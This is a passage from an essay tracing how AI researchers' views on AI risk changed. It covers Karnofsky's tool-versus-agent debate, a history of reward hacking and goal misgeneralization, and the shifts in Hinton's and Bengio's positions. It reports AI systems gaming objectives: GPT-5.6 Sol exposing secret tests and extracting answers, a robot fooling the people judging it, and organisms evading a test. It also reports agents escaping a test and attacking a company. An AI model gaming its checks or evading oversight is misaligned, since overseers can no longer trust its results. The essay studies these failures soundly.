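Ng's case shows that a researcher could understand the advances in perception, be impressed by them, and still think that machines which could threaten people were very far off. His comparison also implies that nobody can usefully prepare for such machines now. Dietterich's project is a reasonable reply to that, because a system that recognises when it can't handle a situation is useful in a self-driving car and might also be useful in something much more powerful.

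### What changed the profession's mind

The three tests for whether a finding changed someone's mind point to advances in machine perception here. The panel already had Good's and Vinge's arguments in 2009 and remained calm. Then came the breakthroughs in perception, which Selman cited at the time as the main reason for the change. The open letter cited progress in general. None of these records cites a discouraging finding as the cause.

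*Superintelligence*, which appeared before the conference, complicates this explanation. It may have persuaded people who would not have read it if neural networks had still been failing. Selman does not list the book among his reasons, although its author spoke in the same session.

The evidence that researchers acted differently is weaker than the number of grants suggests. In 2009 the panel had recommended research on machines that explain their reasoning, so Veloso could have taken her grant without changing her mind. Some researchers will have applied because Musk and Open Philanthropy made money available.

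### Karnofsky's case for tools

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks as well as benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not start out believing that a powerful AI would be benevolent, but he doubted that giving money to the Singularity Institute would help. Some of its supporters told him that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He compared this argument to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that paying seems sensible even if he is almost certainly lying.

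Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, went further and argued that the institute was preparing for the wrong kind of machine, an agent rather than a tool. Google Maps was his example of a tool. It considers many routes, scores them for distance and traffic, and shows the user the best one. The user can then follow that route, ignore it or change the settings. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the best-scoring action itself.

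He argued that programmers can usually separate calculating an answer from acting on it, and that almost all existing software already works as a tool. A very intelligent tool would display its answer and its reasoning, and would have no motive to trick anyone, because its instructions don't include bringing about a result in the world. People could use it to test ideas for a safe agent before building one. He accepted that tools could be dangerous, but thought them much safer than agents. On this view, ordinary software development already leads towards the safer kind of AI, so the argument is a version of the belief that engineers can fix problems as they arise.

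Karnofsky was more pessimistic about agents than the institute was. He asked readers to imagine a design for a Friendly agent, with a proof of its safety that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from switching it on at over 90%, reasoning that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He accused the institute of encouraging people to build such an agent.

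### Replies to the tool argument

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded that it had not written a clear answer to the point about tools. Yudkowsky published a reply later that year, arguing that Google Maps looks safe because anyone can understand a route. But if a machine recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could check the answer by looking at it, and anyone approving it would have to trust the machine.

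The machine would also have to choose how to explain itself, and this is hard to make safe. Suppose a treatment would help a patient, and she would accept it 50% of the time after an honest explanation and 90% of the time after a frightening exaggeration. A program that picks whichever explanation leads to the best result for patients will exaggerate. Yudkowsky thought that scoring explanations by the accuracy of the beliefs they produce would create other problems, since a machine can make a grim prediction come true by announcing it.

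Karnofsky had tried to rule this out by saying that a tool's second step only summarises, so it does not maximise anything. That works for a map. The disagreement is about whether it could work for a plan with a million steps, where any summary leaves out nearly everything and something has to decide what to keep. Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky settled the question.

It was also unclear whether people would be content with tools. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, had suggested to Karnofsky in 2011 that it would be trivial to turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore Friendly AI research, so the remedy was better security. But people need not be reckless to build agents. Yudkowsky pointed out that much software already acts without asking, including stability control in cars and programs that trade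 shares in microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. AI companies have since built many agents, for much the same reason.

### What Karnofsky said changed his mind

None of these replies was the main thing that persuaded Karnofsky, according to the account Open Philanthropy published in 2016. He had felt unqualified to judge the institute's arguments himself. Because hardly any experts endorsed them, he had inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to publish. His best guess was that these had something to do with tools and agents.

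In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking silly, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When *Superintelligence* came out, the criticisms he read did not convince him, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. After the Puerto Rico conference, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, and that no academic field had real expertise in the question.

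Karnofsky had learned more about the people he relied on to be right about AI than about AI itself. Their silence had reassured him, but it turned out to be very little evidence that AI was safe. This counts against the default assumption only indirectly, because it removes a reason to believe AI is safe without adding a reason to think it dangerous.

His inference was sensible but weaker than he made it sound. The conference was a poor place to look for sceptics, because people who already took the subject seriously had organised it. At least one sceptic, Ng, had publicly given an argument. Researchers who think a problem is centuries away may also never bother to work out a detailed reply.

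A second reason for the change is closer to a discouraging finding. As Karnofsky learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, he came to think that with these methods it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and extremely hard to see how the system reached its answers. His proposal had required both a tool and a clear view of its reasoning. He still thought the approach might work, but saw a greater risk that it would fail. The finding came from the same methods that were making AI more capable, so it is hard to separate discouragement from growing capability as reasons for the change.

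Records from the time support most of the story. In June 2014 Karnofsky wrote that his current guess was that experts were neglecting the problem, rather than ignoring it for good reasons. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy, the grant-making project that had grown out of GiveWell, called the conference "a major update", though it still ranked AI below biosecurity. The point about reinforcement learning has less support because it rests on the 2016 account, as does Karnofsky's statement that he changed his mind during 2015 about how soon AI would transform the world. He already accepted by then that the risk was real, so expecting that change sooner made him more willing to spend money on the risk but did not first convince him of it.

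Karnofsky certainly acted differently. In 2015 Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) added $1,186,000 to Musk's money so that the Future of Life Institute could fund more of the applications. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year, and Open Philanthropy assigned a member of staff to it full-time.

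Karnofsky therefore passes all three tests, and the finding in his case was that the experts he had imagined did not exist. Growing capability probably still played an indirect part. He was waiting to hear from AI researchers, and Selman's slides suggest that many of them became willing to discuss the danger only after their machines had learned to interpret images.

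## Trained systems that gamed their objectives, 1981 to 2026

From the early 1980s, long before most AI researchers took an interest in safety, some programs that learned or evolved achieved high scores without doing what their makers wanted. People usually fixed the fault and told the story as a joke. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers argued that such faults had general causes and would probably become more common as AI systems grew more complex.

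### Eurisko and the creatures that would not jump

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote the program Eurisko to discover new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It also looked for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, each concept carried a record of its creator and a score for its worth, up to 1,000.

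*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic called H59 that quickly reached a worth of 999. At first Lenat could not see why, but then he found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program could not change.

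Lenat was happy for Eurisko to exploit other people's rules. In 1981 it designed the winning fleet for a war-game tournament, largely by finding oddities in the rulebook. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The organisers closed the loopholes, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat counted exploiting the rules as a success because he wanted to win the tournament, whereas H59 was a bug because he wanted useful heuristics.

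*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 stories about evolving programs, which copy themselves with random changes. In many experiments, a score chosen by the researcher decides which copies reproduce. One researcher, Krcah, wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores increased nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that they still weren't jumping. They had evolved into long poles with heads on top, which fell over and swung their feet into the air.

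Another researcher, Ofria, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms still got faster, because they evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves during it. Ofria then made the test look like the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to do them only some of the time, so some of the faster ones passed. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent. Selection had kept whichever organisms passed the test, without any of them intending to deceive him.

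Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually treated such results as obstacles, fixed the bug and passed the story on by word of mouth, often as comic relief in talks. Researchers therefore saw discouraging results for decades but did not publish most of them as findings.

### The cleaning robot and the boat race

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues treated such failures as a subject for research. They wrote that AI would probably be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity" and thought that talk of superintelligence could make discussions of accidents needlessly speculative. Their main example was an office-cleaning robot, which could close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it were rewarded for each one it cleaned.

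They answered the objection that each case merely shows one designer choosing a bad objective. In their view, several general causes make good objectives hard to choose:

- A robot can only check its work through imperfect senses, so designers have to reward what it perceives.
- A measure may match success only until the robot aims at it. A robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.
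- Complicated systems offer more loopholes, just as longer programs contain more bugs.
- Something physical has to calculate the reward, and a capable enough robot could tamper with it.

Amodei and colleagues accepted that engineers could correct these faults in simple systems without much harm, but expected the faults to become more serious in agents that acted over longer periods. They proposed experiments and remedies, such as planting a loophole that sets off an alarm when an agent uses it. Wiener and Good had not given graduate students anything comparable to work on.

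That December, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei gave a real example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the route. The game does not directly reward progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

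Reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used, can produce this behaviour in a few steps:

1. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, and the boat sometimes hits a target.
2. The learning rule makes actions that led to more points more likely. It has no other information about what a race is for.
3. The boat happens to enter the lagoon, where turning brings it back to the targets as they reappear. Turning therefore becomes more likely.
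4. When the boat leaves the lagoon, it earns fewer points in the same time, so leaving becomes less likely.
5. Further training improves the timing of the circle. Fires and collisions do not discourage the agent unless they cost more points than the targets bring in.

The learning rule worked properly. As DeepMind (2020) explained, rewarding the boat for hitting targets had changed which strategy was best, so a more capable learner would have had no more reason to finish the race. The program demonstrated Wiener's point about putting the wrong purpose into a machine.

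DeepMind's explanation also suggests a fix, which is to give the boat a point for every metre it moves forward along the course and take one away for every metre it moves back. A circle that goes 50 metres forward and 50 metres back then scores 50 − 50 = 0, so the boat gains nothing by circling. But this only works when designers can measure progress.

### Learning the reward from people

OpenAI and DeepMind tried letting people judge an agent's behaviour when its goal was hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward.

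If R_A and R_B are the total rewards the model predicts for clips A and B, it estimates the chance that a person prefers A as:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score relative to B's. After many choices, the model can score clips that nobody has judged.

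The method worked well on simulated robots. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task by hand, and their backflip was less elegant. Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

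However, one robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. The method had removed the need for a written score, but the agent could still exploit the judges' mistakes.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described a similar trick, in which the cleaning robot covers a mess with something it can't see through. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that better reward models could in principle stop agents from exploiting errors of this kind. But it also says that whether this can work in practice is one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the method's greatest weakness.

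Developers later used human feedback to train language models, including GPT-4 and Claude. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the subject, calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue." It gives the example of a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

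An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded it only for doing so, with 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

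Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

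A success rate can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, but most of these successes were probably accidents. The agent did not seek out the coin and ran straight past it, and a baseline agent got the coin almost as often, 55.5% of the time.

Running to the right may not count as a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end instead, although further tests favoured the simpler explanation. In either case, someone who saw only the training levels would have thought that the agent's goal was the coin. The proofs about shutdown buttons also leave open which goal an agent has learned in training.

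Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had chosen it themselves. Other cases were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for that corner even after they began varying the cheese's position slightly. They had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

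### Language models that cheat

By 2025 researchers were testing for cheating directly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tasks whose automatic checks contradict the instructions, so an agent that passes every check must have violated them. According to the paper, researchers still lack a theory of when and why models cheat. In one experiment, reward hacking also led to other kinds of bad behaviour.

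In June 2026, cheating made it hard to measure what a leading model could do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

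The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. This was the lowest estimate, and it may be too low because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting exploits as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regarded none of the estimates as robust, though other evidence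 suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also warned that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

### Ordinary bugs?

Someone who believes engineers will fix problems as they arise could find plenty of support in this history. Lenat protected his code, Ofria eventually removed the fast organisms, the white lines helped people judge depth, and a few randomly placed coins improved the CoinRun agent. Nobody was harmed in any of these cases. Lehman and colleagues also report that some researchers used the exploits to find bugs in their own simulators.

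A fault can be fixed only if someone notices it, which weakens this argument. Krcah's second set of creatures looked very successful until he watched them. Fixing one loophole may also expose another. In one of Lehman and colleagues' stories, an evolved solution to a problem about carbon put every atom in the same place. The physicists corrected their model, but the next solution broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

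There is also a mathematical reason to expect loopholes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce the true reward. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each clean room minus 2 for each broken vase, but its designers forget to include the vases in the substitute reward. If the robot cleans one more room and breaks one more vase, the substitute reward rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 1.

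Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is nearly universal. Some change in behavior will raise the substitute reward while lowering the true one, unless the two rewards rank every possible way of behaving identically or one of them is constant, and a constant reward teaches an agent nothing. The theorem shows that a loophole exists, but not that an agent will find it in training or that the loss will be large. An imperfect reward may still be good enough for an agent that is weak or whose designers have limited what it can do.

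METR's result is harder to dismiss as an ordinary bug. METR can close the loopholes it knows about, but checking whether a repair has worked requires trustworthy tests, and the model was exploiting the tests. METR found the openness of the cheating partly reassuring, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its models and with not penalising what they write in their reasoning, since penalties would put pressure on them to hide their intentions. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

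METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's organisms had done something similar without any intelligence. So the claim that these are fixable bugs is true of most known cases, but fewer detected cases would not be enough to show that developers had fixed the rest.

### Little testimony of changed minds

Few people are on record as saying that these failures made them stop assuming advanced AI would go well. After describing H59, Lenat carried on with Eurisko and looked forward to the 1983 tournament. Most of the people behind the 2016 and 2017 experiments were already worried. Dario Amodei had helped review safety grants in 2015, before the boat race, and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the work on human comparisons, had written in 2008 that a superintelligence might kill everyone. Others may have changed their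 minds without writing it down.

The failures affected what safety researchers worked on. Christiano and colleagues argued for learning rewards from people partly because goals are hard to write down. The boat race probably didn't prompt this work, because OpenAI said it was already exploring human feedback when it published the example.

H59 had shown in the early 1980s that a program could raise its own score without doing useful work, but no research field grew out of it. Similar behaviour received serious attention in 2016, after several years of rapid progress in machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* opens with that progress. This suggests that people took the failures seriously more because AI was becoming more capable than because of the failures themselves. But the newer evidence was also better, because the boat had learned through a general method that researchers expected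 to use in much more powerful systems.

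## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio change their public position, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on neural networks. In the spring of 2023, Hinton and Bengio began warning the public that people might lose control of AI and that it might even cause human extinction. LeCun, who had seen the same systems appear, thought the warnings were wrong.

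### Hinton in 2015

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton that year, before Hinton became alarmed. Hinton had just given the keynote speech at a Royal Society conference. He told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

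Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In 2015 Hinton did not assume that advanced AI would turn out well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) listed him among the reputable researchers who made concern about AI look respectable. But he believed the danger was more than fifty years away, and he carried on with his research. He later told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

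### What he said in May 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he said he was not very confident in it. The 2015 conversation shows that he remembered his old view fairly accurately.

One of Hinton's reasons was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He had long regarded this as a test of understanding. A joke usually depends on something it leaves out, such as a second meaning of a word, and an explanation has to supply it. On its own, PaLM's success is modest evidence of understanding, because the model may have been trained on explanations of similar jokes.

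His other reason was that digital machines can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot. It works like this:

1. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another.
2. Engineers can copy the weights exactly onto many computers, and every copy then does the same calculation in the same way.
3. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change.
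4. The computers exchange these changes, average them and apply the average to every copy. The copies are identical again, and each has learned from data that only one of them saw.

Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, so the strength of a connection in one person's brain would be useless in another's. A teacher has to put what she knows into words, and her student has to adjust his own brain until he can do the same thing. Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gives the rate of speech as about 39 bits a second. At that rate, sending the weights of a network with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years, compared with under three minutes over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second.

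The comparison overstates the computers' advantage, because many of those bits are redundant and a short sentence can teach a great deal to someone who already knows the subject. But developers do train large models in roughly this way, and had done so for years. By 2023, Hinton had changed his opinion of how well it worked. He pointed out that the largest language models had about 1% as many connections as a human brain, yet stored far more facts than any one person knows.

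Both reasons concern capability, and suggest that machines will overtake people sooner than Hinton had expected, but not that they will do harm. His case for harm relied on the argument about instrumental goals. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he says in Rothman's profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, and he adds that nobody knows how to stop machines from wanting it. Omohundro had made this argument in 2008. Hinton was already pessimistic about control in 2015, so his view of the danger had changed much less than his estimate of when it would arrive.

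### Bengio and the book that did not persuade him

In an August 2023 essay, Bengio says that for most of his career he hardly thought about harmful uses of his research, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. In 2019 he reviewed a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that a machine smarter than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. He understood the argument, but still thought that AI was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and doubted that anyone could design safety measures for machines so unlike the ones he knew.

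When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He had argued in his papers that such reasoning would need some missing ingredient, but OpenAI seemed to have achieved it mainly with more computing power and more or better data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

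After this he began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This was somewhat discouraging, but he had gone looking for a solution because the machines had already alarmed him.

In the same months, Bengio also noticed that people could make a harmless model malicious with a little extra training, at almost no cost, and that a program called AutoGPT had turned a chat model into an agent acting on the internet. Jaan Tallinn had warned Karnofsky in 2011 that someone could turn a tool into an agent in much the same way. Both of Bengio's observations count against the idea that a well-behaved model will stay that way, but they matter only because the models had become capable enough to be worth misusing.

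Bengio's case is close to a natural experiment. Russell's argument did not change his course in 2019, but much the same argument did in 2023, after AI systems had improved enormously. By the tests used for the earlier cases, that improvement therefore explains his change better than the argument does. He wrote down this explanation within months and changed his work.

Bengio also gives a psychological explanation, saying that people look for reassuring arguments because it is painful to think their life's work might be destructive. He told TIME in August 2023 that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that he did not take the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that love, not fear, led him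 to act.

This helps to explain why he resisted for so long, but it is not evidence about how large the danger is. A researcher may dismiss a risk because she cannot bear to think about it, and the risk may still be small. Bengio accepts that he probably has biases of his own. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

At the end of May 2023, Hinton and Bengio became the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement. As quoted in Obsolete, a publication about AI, it calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed, including the heads of leading AI companies, but LeCun did not. The statement is much blunter than the 2015 open letter, which mentioned only "potential pitfalls". But it gives no reasons, so people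 who feared quite different things could sign it.

### Bengio's replies to the sceptics

In July 2024, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answered objections he had heard in debates, many of them with LeCun.

To people who think human-level AI is decades away, he replies that nobody can be sure of this, since most researchers, himself included, failed to foresee ChatGPT. One further breakthrough might be enough, such as a way to combine GPT-4's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go. Laws and treaties take years to prepare, so governments cannot wait until they know when human-level AI will arrive. This is a good reply because it requires only that the timing be uncertain. The unexpected leap in 2022 shows that experts' confidence about timing is worth little, even though it does not show that the next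 leap will come soon.

Bengio also answers people who expect a very intelligent machine to be kind. He uses the argument about instrumental goals, and adds that someone might deliberately give a machine the goal of keeping itself running. Such a machine would have a reason to control or get rid of the people who could switch it off. He argues persuasively that kindness is not guaranteed, but his argument, like the orthogonality thesis, leaves open how likely the bad outcome is.

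He gives a more original reply to those who trust companies to build only well-behaved AI. Profit and safety can conflict, he says, as they did with fossil fuels and with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. And even a well-meaning company must describe in words what its machine may not do. Suppose it tells an AI to double its profits without misleading customers. The rule causes no trouble if better products are enough. Otherwise, the AI has to search for the most profitable plan that the rule does not clearly forbid, and the harder the goal, the more this becomes a search for loopholes. The AI might, for example, write a contract in which every sentence is true but nobody can understand the whole.

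Bengio adds that engineers design how modern AI learns but do not directly design its behaviour. He cites research on reward tampering and instrumental goals, and says that researchers have already detected evidence of such inclinations. By 2024 he was using these discouraging findings to defend a view he had reached a year earlier.

### Why LeCun was not persuaded

LeCun drew a different conclusion from ChatGPT and GPT-4. He thinks language models are fluent but do not understand the physical world or plan well, so he does not see their success as a sign that superhuman AI is near. In June 2023 he told the BBC that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He had already argued that nobody has reason to build a drive for power into machines, which is similar to what Samuel told Wiener in 1960.

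The three men must disagree about more than language models. LeCun has said that human-level AI might be possible within five to ten years by other methods, which is close to Bengio's estimate. Someone could accept all of LeCun's criticisms of language models and still worry about the machines he hopes to build.

A more important disagreement is about who chooses a machine's goals. LeCun wants a system that plans by searching for actions that achieve the objective people have given it, within guardrails it cannot change. If engineers can build this, the machine will have only the aims they intended, and they can improve the guardrails as they improved aircraft. Bengio's example of the profitable contract is an objection to this, because a guardrail is another rule with loopholes. So is Hinton's argument about control, since an objective that people chose may still give the machine a reason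 to seek power. LeCun's approach relies on the loopholes showing up while they are still harmless, so his opponents have to show that at least one serious loophole might go unnoticed until it causes harm.

Bengio and LeCun also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. LeCun thinks that people who predict disaster from machines nobody has designed should first make their case. Bengio describes a similar disagreement between physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Szilard's rule is better for deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely.

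### Three ways to build a safer machine

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in 2025. He wants to start with what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own in the world. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the probability was too high. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he describes this as a possible path towards safe agents.

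This is a descendant of Karnofsky's tool and shares some of its weaknesses. People would have to trust the estimate in cases they could not check, and a company in a hurry could leave the guardrail out. The design does answer part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the system is meant to output a probability, not to choose the explanation that has the best effect on a listener. In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that the work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. He became more hopeful while AI was growing more capable, which shows that his views depend on research results as well as on timing.

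At a conference in August 2025, Hinton proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became smarter than them. He based the idea on a baby's control over its mother, the one exception he had allowed in 2015. But nobody knows how to train such an instinct. A mother who loves her baby also still decides where it lives and when it sleeps, so the proposal does more to have AI care for people than to keep them in control.

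LeCun answered that Hinton was suggesting a simpler version of an approach LeCun had advocated for years, whose guardrails include submission to humans and empathy. The two proposals are alike, but LeCun expects engineers to be able to carry his out, while Hinton regards doing so as an unsolved problem on which human survival may depend.

### The intelligence explosion paper of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about AI that improves AI, an idea Good described in 1965. Its co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. LeCun took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie”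 periculoasă*.

The paper's argument starts from the fact that software can be copied. Once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. This larger workforce would then build better AI, which would enlarge the workforce again.

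Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on diminishing returns, which Chan and colleagues measure with a quantity called *r*. In the standard model, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more research, and there are three cases:

- If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.
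- If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last, so a first doubling in six months leads to a second in 4.8 months and a third in 3.8.

The paper cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

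That condition may not hold. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that automation has not yet reached the necessary threshold. Some of their most striking evidence comes from the companies themselves, such as Anthropic's report that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

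The paper does cite discouraging findings, including that recent systems have become harder to oversee and that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that summer and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. These support its section on losing control, but it bases its main claim, that the matter is urgent, on how fast AI is automating research. Hinton made the same point in a post on 3 October, saying that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old but many leading researchers only recently came to believe that it could happen soon (reported by 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*).

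### Hinton in November 2026

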